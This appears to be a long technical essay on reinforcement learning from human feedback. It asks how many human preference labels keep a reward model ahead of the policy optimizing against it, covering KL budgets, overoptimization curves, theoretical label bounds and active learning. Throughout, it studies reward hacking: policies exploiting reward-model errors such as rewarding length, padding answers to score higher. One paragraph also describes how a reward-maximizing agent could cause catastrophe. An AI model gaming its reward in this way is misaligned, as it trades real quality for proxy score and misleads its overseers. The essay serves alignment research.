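# How many human labels does it take to keep a reward model ahead of its optimizer?

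## What does it mean for a reward model to stay ahead of its optimizer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a formula, the reward function, which gives a number to each thing the system does. The system then learns by trial and error to collect higher numbers. Nobody has a reward function for "a helpful answer to this question", so RLHF uses a model of human judgement instead. RLHF grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF is now a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

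A reward model is a network that models human judgement. It is fitted to people's choices between answers, and it makes mistakes. A common one is to overrate long answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention that they had seen optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Length is still the recurring example in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). A small mistake of this kind does little harm while the reward model only grades ordinary answers, but it causes trouble when training searches for the answers the reward model grades highest.

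### The RLHF loop

Training begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. This model, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The policy produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. That choice is one label. Labellers often also rate how strongly they prefer the answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly keep only which answer won.

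Next, the developers fit scores to the labels. Nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the network until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

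A reward model can learn to overvalue length from these comparisons. Suppose that one answer in each labelled pair is usually about 100 words longer than the other, and that people pick the longer one 60% of the time because it tends to be more complete. A lead of 0.4 points corresponds to that 60%, so a reward model that adds 0.4 points for every extra 100 words fits the labels well. But if one answer is 1,000 words longer, a gap no labeller has seen, the same rule gives it a lead of four points, which predicts that 98% of people would choose it.

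Finally, the developers train the policy on the scores. The score from the reward model is the proxy reward, and the score the designer truly wants is the gold reward. Whatever raises the proxy reward is the optimizer. In reinforcement learning the usual objective is

average proxy reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

where the number β sets the price of moving away. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form: take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by exp(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, the four-point lead of the long answer makes it 55 times as likely, relative to the short one, as it was before training. With β = 0.5 the factor is about 3,000.

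The loop can then start again with on-policy labels, which are labels on answers from the new policy. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2 (2023). Present systems mix human labels with other signals. For its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) combined a reward model fitted to human judgements with AI judges and automatic checks. The AI judges' rubrics tended to make answers longer, and the developers' countermeasures included penalizing answers outside an acceptable range of lengths.

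### How hard the optimizer pushes

The "distance" in the objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw answers from the trained policy, take for each one the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and average:

KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), with answers y drawn from π

Here π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting policy. The distance between them is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If training restricts a policy to one in every 3,000 of its former answers and keeps the relative proportions of those answers the same, the policy has moved about 8 nats. The KL budget K is the maximum distance the designer allows.

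A simpler optimizer needs no training at all. In best-of-N selection the starting policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its distance is

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8,192, the logarithm is 9.01 and the fraction is almost exactly 1, so K is about 8 nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reached this value in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Because K grows only with the logarithm of N, reaching even 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers to every prompt.

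*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good answer certain, which moves the model by log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact for long free-form answers, where any single text is very improbable.

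K is also a limited measure of pressure, because it is safe to compare only within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a budget of 8 nats does not represent the same pressure in both.

### The curve, and a definition of "ahead"

As K increases, the proxy reward keeps rising because the optimizer selects for it. The gold reward also rises at first, then peaks and falls. Overoptimization is the range of K where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

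With the reward model that favors length, the early gains are real, because a fuller answer is often better. Once the answer contains what the reader needs, extra words still raise the score but only waste the reader's time. Padding is then an exploit, meaning a kind of answer that the reward model overrates and the optimizer can reach. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) measures this effect in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model. Standard reinforcement learning doubled the model's average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A variant that curbs the reward for length achieved comparable or better quality with 1,178 tokens, so most of the added length did not improve quality as the benchmark measures it. This does not show that gold reward had begun to fall, because the model with the longer answers was also better than the one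 it started from.

Let R(K) be the average gold reward of the policy that a given optimizer reaches at budget K. **A reward model is ahead of its optimizer at K if a little more optimization would still raise R.** If R peaks at K*, the reward model is ahead at budgets below K* and behind at budgets above it. Where R plateaus, the reward model is no longer ahead.

A reward model can stay ahead of its optimizer without being accurate. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, however far the optimizer goes. This reward model misscores practically every answer but never falls behind. A reward model falls behind only if its errors grow in the direction the optimizer moves, as the points for length do.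 Even then, training can still have helped, because a policy a little past the peak is better than the one it started from.

"Ahead" also has no meaning without an optimization budget, because the same reward model may be ahead at N = 16 (about 1.8 nats) and behind at N = 8,192. Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because a learned reward never captures the whole goal. That may well be right about unlimited optimization, but a feasible number of labels might still keep K* above the budget developers use.

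### Three ways to fall behind

A reward model may fall behind its optimizer because it was trained on too few labels. If people who do not care about length judge 20 comparisons, the longer answer will still win 14 or more of them about 6% of the time, and a network that can use many features will learn some that match the labels by chance. In 2,000 comparisons, a coincidence of that size practically never happens. More labels of the same sort fix this problem, but a minimum number may be needed before they help. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

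The labels may also cover the wrong answers. If labellers only see answers of 100 to 400 words, their labels fix the reward model's scores in that range and leave its scores at 1,500 words to extrapolation. This is called poor coverage, meaning that the labelled answers do not represent the answers the optimized policy gives. Random labelling repairs it slowly. Suppose the policy has moved 8 nats by narrowing itself to one in 3,000 of its former answers. Among 100,000 comparisons between random answers from the starting policy, fewer than 70 will include one of these answers. The reward model must now tell these answers apart, but a comparison between two of them should turn up only about once in nine million.

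Poor coverage is easy to miss because developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers instead of the ones its optimizer will produce. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between the distribution where people measure and the one where optimization happens. Benchmark results partly support this. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on RewardBench, long the standard test, from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on seven newer tests.

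The labels may also be wrong. A tired labeller might skim two answers and choose the longer one because it looks more thorough, which records a preference the designer does not want. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into models. With more labels from the same labellers, the reward model only learns their error more exactly. Random inconsistency is a milder problem because it tends to average out. Aouad and colleagues added random noise to their simulated labels until 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones, and their reward models still improved with more data.

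It can be hard to tell which of these has happened with a real reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. It attributes the correlation to the fitting objective because the training data contained no explicit preference for length, but the data could still have contained an implicit one.

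### Why experiments use a gold reward model

Finding the peak of the curve requires gold rewards for a great many answers far from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues tested on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, or just over a million answers to grade. Having people grade that many would cost too much. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000.

Gao and colleagues therefore used a large, fixed reward model in place of the human. This gold model labels pairs of answers, smaller proxy models are trained on those labels, an optimizer maximizes a proxy's score, and the gold model scores the result. In their 2022 study, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 labels. Because the gold model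 can score any text at any time, the experimenter can measure the true reward at every value of K, including values not chosen in advance.

In these experiments, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so the labels cannot contain human error. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy might stay accurate for longer when judged by a gold model than when judged by people. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

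A 2022 experiment by Anthropic did use human labels. As Lambert describes it, the researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy on only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This method catches errors that depend on which examples fell in each half, but not errors that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers.

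### How many labels real systems use

Developers of leading models seldom publish their label counts. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. He identifies NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human sets. The 2024 edition, HelpSteer2-Preference, had 9,125 comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 for the 2025 edition. Three to five people from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators judged each pair, and the developers kept the three judgements that agreed best. The 2025 edition therefore draws on roughly 120,000 human judgements, but a reward model gets only one averaged preference per pair.

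Much larger sets exist, but machines do most of the labelling. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 and trained on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. Language models labelled many of those too, guided by human-verified examples.

An optimizer goes through answers much faster than labellers do. Labellers judged about 81,000 answers to produce the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. Best-of-8,192 selection scores about as many answers for ten prompts.

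## How much optimization can a given number of labels support?

More labels should raise K*, the optimization budget at which gold reward peaks. A developer who knew by how much could decide how many labels to buy for a planned amount of training, or when to stop training with the labels at hand. Researchers described the shape of the gold reward curve in 2022, but a formula linking its peak to the number of labels came only in 2026.

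### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues started from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. Their gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the higher-scoring one as better. The proxy reward models trained on 90,000 of these labels, and the rest served as a test set. Gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, then followed two formulas, in which d is the square root of K:

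best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early rise and β the later fall. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective.) Best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β) and reinforcement learning at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, best-of-N peaks at d = 3, a KL divergence of 9 nats. Halving β moves that peak to 36 nats.

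Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, which fit the policy directly to the labels without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in all three methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula with the logarithm fitted their data well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the fall remains uncertain.

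The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ substantially from them. One question in the 2022 experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10 candidates, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, it gave a much higher score to an answer about a tornado, which stayed on top up to N = 1,000. The gold model scored the tornado far below the sponge. At N = 30,000 the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

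α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. More labels gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the researchers wrote that the dependence of α and β on data was "not as cleanly described" as the dependence on model size. Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to get past the threshold of about 2,000, although the researchers mention internal findings that contradict this.

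They also checked whether the reward models with small datasets had just been trained too little. A reward model that guesses 50-50 on every test comparison has a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same amount of computation as the four passes but lowered the loss to 0.655, so adding new labels helped much more than training longer on the same ones.

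### A ceiling on what M labels can buy

Aouad and colleagues asked how much gold reward any policy could gain from M labels, no matter how the reward model is fitted. Their deliberately simple theoretical model has a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone picks M pairs of answers without knowing their rewards or the prompt, and a labeller judges each pair. The policy then receives the prompt and uses the labels to choose one of the relevant answers.

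The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The gain is whatever the trained policy earns above μ, and the theorem limits it:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The gain therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the KL budget K or the logarithm of the label count. With M = 300,000 labels and p = 1/1,000, log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, so the ceiling on the gain rises until K reaches 6.4 nats, then stays at about 3.6σ.

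p is the share of labelled answers that are useful for a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. If a dataset covered 1,000 prompts with nothing in common, and the new prompt were one of them, p would be about 1/1,000. If every labelled answer were a candidate for every prompt, p would be 1. Because p multiplies M, making each label useful for ten times as many prompts adds 2.3 nats, the same as collecting ten times as many labels.

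### Why the ceiling holds

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum.

The half about K rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P from Q) + log( average of exp(f) under Q )

Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the starting policy's, and let f be t × (gold reward − μ) for some positive number t. The starting policy ignores rewards, so under Q the gold reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

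gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, and the limit is strongest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right-hand side becomes σ√(2K). This half doesn't depend on the number of labels. The result also accounts for the early part of the best-of-N curve from 2022, where gold reward grows roughly as the square root of K.

The other half of the argument counts answers and does not depend on K. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other answer, and an unlabelled answer is worth μ on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant labelled answer, or an unlabelled one if all of those are below average. At most about 2pM labelled answers are relevant, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log(1 + m)) above the mean. Setting m = 2pM gives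 the second term.

This half of the proof allows for perfect knowledge of every labelled answer, so the ceiling would be the same if labellers wrote down exact gold rewards instead of picking the better of two answers. In this model, better judgements cannot make up for unlabelled answers.

### How close a real procedure comes

A ceiling could be far too high, so Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure that approaches it. Take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. For M = 300,000 that means 774 answers and 299,151 comparisons. If the labels contain no noise, they give a complete ranking. The policy then draws at random up to e^K of the ranked answers that are relevant to the prompt and gives the best one. This is best-of-N selection with N = e^K, and it moves the policy by at most K nats. For large K and M the gain approaches

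σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } )

Noisy labels do not change this form. Each answer now appears in hundreds of comparisons, so the share it wins estimates its rank well, and the loss from ranking errors shrinks towards zero as M grows.

Aouad and colleagues call the two bounds tight because the gains differ by a factor of at most √2 when K and M are large. The gap is much wider when measured in labels. The upper bound allows K nats of useful optimization once M reaches about e^K/(2p), while the construction needs about e^(2K)/(2p²). For K = 8 and p = 1, that is about 1,500 labels against 4.4 million. Both numbers grow exponentially with K, but the theorem does not settle how many labels a designer needs.

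Much of the difference comes from sorting. Ranking 774 answers takes every possible comparison if someone must choose all the pairs in advance. A knockout tournament finds the best answer in 773 comparisons because each round's pairs depend on the winners of the last, but the theorem excludes such adaptive queries.

### Why the number of labels grows exponentially

Read backwards, the ceiling gives the least K and the least pM that could produce a given gain.

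| Gain over the starting policy | KL budget needed (nats) | pM needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2 | 3 |
| 3σ | 4.5 | 45 |
| 4σ | 8 | 1,490 |
| 5σ | 12.5 | 134,000 |
| 6σ | 18 | 33 million |

Doubling the gain from 3σ to 6σ takes four times the KL budget and about 740,000 times as many labels. The table gives minimum values for pM, so with p = 1/100, a 6σ gain takes at least 3.3 billion labels.

The square root in the formula comes from the normal distribution, but the exponential growth comes from how rarely random labelling samples the answers that an optimized policy gives. Narrowing a policy to one in 3,000 of its former answers takes about 8 nats. More generally, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, K nats are enough to restrict a policy to answers that together had a probability of e^−K at the start. If answers are drawn at random from the original policy for labelling, only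 about one in e^K will be of this kind.

At 10 nats, e^K is about 22,000. Suppose that a reward model badly overrates one style of padded answer, and that one in 22,000 of the starting policy's answers has this style. In a dataset of 10,000 random comparisons, there is a 40% chance that labellers see no example of it. Yet 10 nats is enough for an optimizer to make every answer use this style. At 11 nats, it could do the same with a style 2.7 times rarer, and the dataset would have to be 2.7 times larger to have the same chance of containing an example.

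A theorem in statistics supports the count without assuming normally distributed rewards. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) studied how to estimate an average under one distribution using draws from another, weighting each draw by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Estimating an optimized policy's gold reward from labels on the starting policy's answers is the same kind of problem. They proved that about e^K draws are necessary and sufficient for a reliable estimate in general, provided the logarithm of the probability ratio stays fairly close to its average. Their result leaves a range of sample sizes around e^K undecided. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives an exact condition that settles this range for estimates of rare-event probabilities.

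The same growth appears if one starts from the reward model's average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let ε² be the mean squared error of the reward model on the starting policy's answers. They describe coverage by a number C. To compute it, draw answers from the policy one would like to reach, take for each the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the starting policy, and average. Whatever method selects the answers, they proved, there are cases where its gold reward falls short of the desired policy's by at least

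¼ √(C ε²)

C is at least e^K, where K is the distance to the desired policy. If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, a common rate in statistics, M has to grow at least as fast as e^K to keep this shortfall constant.

This is a worst case, in which the reward model errs only on the rare answers that matter. The other arguments also depend on the assumption that labels on common answers carry no information about rare ones. Real reward models generalize between answers, and the more accurately they do so, the fewer labels they need.

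### What on-policy labels change

The count of e^K applies to answers drawn from the starting policy. Once training has made padded answers common, a developer who labels the new policy's answers will find them right away. A developer can also cover the distance in steps. Suppose training moves the policy by 10 nats in five rounds of 2 nats each, with new labels before each round, and each round narrows the range of answers. The answers each round favors make up about one in seven of those the current policy already writes. Finding one such answer in every round takes about 37 draws in total, compared with about 22,000 draws from the starting policy to find one of the final answers.

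Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning formula. If α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances d add up, then splitting the same total distance into k rounds raises the final gold reward by

β × d × log k

Four rounds would bring twice the improvement of two. The researchers expected this estimate to fail beyond some number of rounds but did not test whether it does.

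A more careful analysis gives a smaller saving. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO for policies that depend on a fixed list of features, so a label on one answer also gives information about answers with similar features. Reaching an error of ε takes at least about C/ε² labels in the worst case if all the labeled answers come from the starting policy, where C is a coverage term based on the features. If new labels are collected in each round, it takes about C × log(1/ε) labels, plus a term that grows as 1/ε² but does not involve C. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the part that depends on C falls from 100C to about 2.3C. The first batch must still contain about C labels, because its answers come from the starting policy. C can be much smaller than the probability ratios suggest, but it is exponential in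 the worst case.

On-policy labels do not always help enough. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) discusses an earlier result that online DPO, which collects labels on the current policy's own answers, can need about as many labels as the largest ratio between the probabilities that the best policy and the starting policy give the same answer. If a good answer is very rare and nothing the policy writes leads towards it, the policy may never produce it to be labelled. Methods that explore deliberately can keep the number of labels manageable, but the paper proves that the number of answers they must generate still grows with that ratio.

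These hard cases concern good answers that the policy has not found. Exploits are easier to handle in one respect, because a rare exploit does little harm until the optimizer reaches it, and by then it is common among the policy's own answers. Labelling those answers exposes it without a separate search. On-policy labels are therefore better suited to keeping a reward model ahead of its optimizer than to finding the best possible answer. They would not raise the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues, though, because with independent rewards every newly labelled answer is another random draw, wherever it comes from.

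### What the 2026 experiment measured

To test their formula, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of questions to chatbots and had a small language model write 600 answers to each. They paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 comparisons from all 1,000.

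For each proxy reward model, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks, with four choices of f. They repeated this with noisy labels, with larger proxies, and with a second optimizer, tilting. Tilting reweights the 8,192 answers by the exponential of their scores, as ideal reinforcement learning would. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for.

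| Proxy, labels and optimizer | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peaks clearly grow much more slowly than √M. Whether they grow as √log M or log M is less clear. For the smallest proxy, the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M did better in statistical tests.

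Only an enormous range of M would separate these curves. Between 600 and 300,000 labels, log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is nearly a straight line over that range. If the two curves start and end at the same points, they are never further apart than about 4% of the total rise. The square root also depends on normally distributed rewards, so there is no strong reason to expect it in real data. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values. With either curve, each further step in gold reward requires multiplying the number of labels.

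The agreement between experiment and theory is less direct than the fits suggest. All 128 test prompts were new to the reward models, and nobody had labelled their answers. In the theorem, a policy gains nothing from unlabelled answers, so a literal reading gives pM = 0 and predicts no gain. The measured gains came entirely from generalization between answers, which the theorem represents only through the stand-in p. The experiment is good evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but it does not confirm the theorem's explanation for it.

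The number of prompts rose with the number of labels, at a constant 300 comparisons per prompt, so the gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would probably have helped far less.

The optimizer was also fairly weak. Best-of-8,192 stops near 8 nats, where the ceiling is 4σ regardless of the number of labels. Under the theorem, optimization beyond 8 nats can still be useful with 300,000 labels unless p is below about 0.005. The fits also describe the peak's height, but a designer deciding when to stop needs its position. If gold reward was still rising at N = 8,192 for the best-trained reward models, the true peak lay beyond the range tested and was higher than the experiment could show.

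### Choosing when to stop

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, but a developer can measure K* once and then add the logarithm of the factor by which the number of labels grows. If gold reward peaks at 6 nats with 10,000 labels, this rule puts the peak at 8.3 nats with 100,000 and at 10.6 nats with a million. In best-of-N selection, N can therefore grow in proportion to M.

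A more cautious rule follows from Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall of best-of-N, which is roughly C/N + √(N ε²). As N grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, but the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is smallest when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3). If ε² falls as 1/M, the best N grows only as the cube root of M. Ten times as many labels then justify about twice as many candidates, or roughly 0.8 nats more instead of 2.3.

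The useful budget grows with the logarithm of M under both rules, but three times faster under the first than under the cautious one. The construction of Aouad and colleagues supports a budget of about half of log M, which lies between them. The first rule gives the largest budget that any reward model could support, while the cautious rule guards against errors in the worst possible places. A trained reward model probably falls between the two, but the published fits do not show where.

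Optimizing beyond what the labels support can make gold reward either level off or fall. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an ideal reward model scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels. When those scores are optimized, gold reward plateaus but never falls. Trained networks give confident scores to answers unlike any they have seen, so optimizing their scores can lower gold reward. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can get steadily worse as N grows, and observed this on a set of school mathematics problems. Their alternative selection rule limits how much the probability of rare answers can increase, and its accuracy on the same problems levelled off instead of falling.

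The drop may be much worse for an AI agent that acts in the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A label that records which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Like the theorem about labels, this result ties the safe amount of optimization to the information in the reward, but exceeding that amount does far more harm than losing an improvement.

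A stopping point found with one optimizer does not carry over to another, because KL is comparable only within one method. OpenAI reported that the true objective typically began to fall at around 10 nats on tasks such as summarization, but this figure applies only to reinforcement learning. How a developer enforces the limit seems to matter less. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, gold reward depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They cautioned that this could depend on their training settings.

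A developer who starts with the 40,476 human comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* would need about 110,000 comparisons in total to support one more nat of useful optimization under the first rule, and about 813,000 under the cautious rule.

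## When does choosing what to label save exponentially many labels?

Most of the counts so far assume that people label answers drawn at random or pairs fixed in advance. A developer could instead use the labels collected so far to pick the most useful comparison to label next. This is called active learning, while learning from randomly chosen examples is called passive learning. In the best case, a dozen chosen labels are as useful as thousands of random ones, but in other cases choosing does not help at all.

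The classical theory concerns classifiers, which sort examples into two classes. For a reward model, an example is a pair of answers, and the classes are "the first is better" and "the second is better". The learner starts with a set of candidate classifiers, called hypotheses, and a large pool of unlabelled examples, which are easy to get here because a language model can generate as many answers as needed. The learner must find a classifier whose error rate is, with high probability, at most ε above that of the best hypothesis. The number of labels this takes is called the label complexity.

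### Finding a cut-off

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to w words and find anything longer tedious. To find w, a developer takes answers of many lengths and pairs each one with a copy that has 100 extra words. People prefer the copy when the original has fewer than w words, and the original when it has more. Assume for now that they never make mistakes, so w is the only unknown.

The first example in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) is finding a cut-off on a line. Locating the cut-off to accuracy ε takes about 1/ε labels if the points are random, but only about log(1/ε) if the learner chooses which points to label.

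With random labels, the developer can estimate the cut-off w as the length of the shortest labelled original that beat its copy. This estimate misjudges only the pairs whose lengths lie between w and the estimate. Its error exceeds 0.001 only if no labelled pair falls in the stretch just above w that contains one pair in 1,000. After m random labels, the chance of this is 0.999^m, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 labels.

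Suppose the developer sorts the same 3,000 pairs by length, this time without their labels. The copy must win in every pair up to some point, and the original in every pair after it. Someone labels the middle pair. If the copy wins there, it also wins in all the shorter pairs, so that one label gives the answers for half of the pool. The developer then repeats the step on the remaining half. After 12 labels, all 3,000 answers are known, and the estimate of w is the same as the one from random labelling. For ε = 0.0001, random labelling takes about 30,000 labels and this binary search takes 15.

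In active learning, an "exponential" saving means that passive learning needs exponentially more labels than active learning does. For the KL budget K, "exponential" described how the number of labels grew with the amount of optimization. The two are connected. A classifier with an error rate of ε can be wrong about every answer of a kind rarer than ε. K nats of optimization can single out answers as rare as e^−K, so a reward model needs an ε of about e^−K to be reliable on them. Random labelling then takes about e^K labels, while binary search takes a number proportional to log(e^K), which is K. At 10 nats, that means about 66,000 random labels or 17 chosen ones. Each further nat multiplies the number of random labels by 2.7 and adds only one or two chosen labels.

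### Asking only where the hypotheses disagree

Binary search works only if the examples can be sorted. A more general method tracks the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with every label so far. If the copy won at 300 words and lost at 700, the version space contains every cut-off between 300 and 700. All of these cut-offs make the same prediction for a 200-word answer, so labelling that pair would add no information.

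In 1994, David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner turned this into an algorithm. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) describes it as the most standard one for labels without noise. The algorithm goes through random examples and requests an example's label only if two hypotheses in the version space disagree about it. On the 3,000 pairs it needs about 15 labels on average, three more than binary search, because a random pair rarely splits the version space exactly in half.

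The saving depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the hypotheses get closer to the truth. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient θ. Take all hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a share r of the examples. Let D(r) be the share of examples on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree. Then

θ = the largest value of D(r)/r, over all r greater than ε

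For the cut-off, a hypothesis within r of the truth can lie up to r above or below it, so D(r) is at most 2r and θ is 2.

The number of labels the algorithm needs is, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors,

θ × d × log(1/ε)

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. For a cut-off, d is 1. The formula comes from counting labels between one halving of the error and the next. Suppose all remaining hypotheses are within r of the truth. Passive learning would need about d/r random labels to halve that distance. Of those examples, only a share of θ × r falls where the hypotheses still disagree, so the algorithm pays for about θ × d labels and infers the rest. Getting from an error near 1 down to ε takes about log(1/ε) halvings. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) cites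 a matching result by Hanneke, that no method can in general do with fewer than about θ × d labels.

### Where choosing does not help

Dasgupta's second case differs only slightly from the first. The examples now lie on a circle, and each hypothesis is a straight line that separates positive examples from negative ones. The default hypothesis labels every example positive. Each of the others cuts off a small slice of the circle and labels only the examples in that slice negative. If each slice contains one in 1,000 examples, 1,000 slices fit around the circle without overlapping.

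Suppose that one of the 1,000 slices is negative, and the learner has to find out which. A label from any one slice will almost certainly be positive, which rules out that slice and leaves 999. The learner must test about 500 slices to have an even chance of finding the negative one, whatever order it tests them in. More generally, Dasgupta proved that if N hypotheses each differ from a default on a separate region, and each region holds more than a fraction ε of the examples, then some of them take at least N labels to learn, however many unlabelled examples are available.

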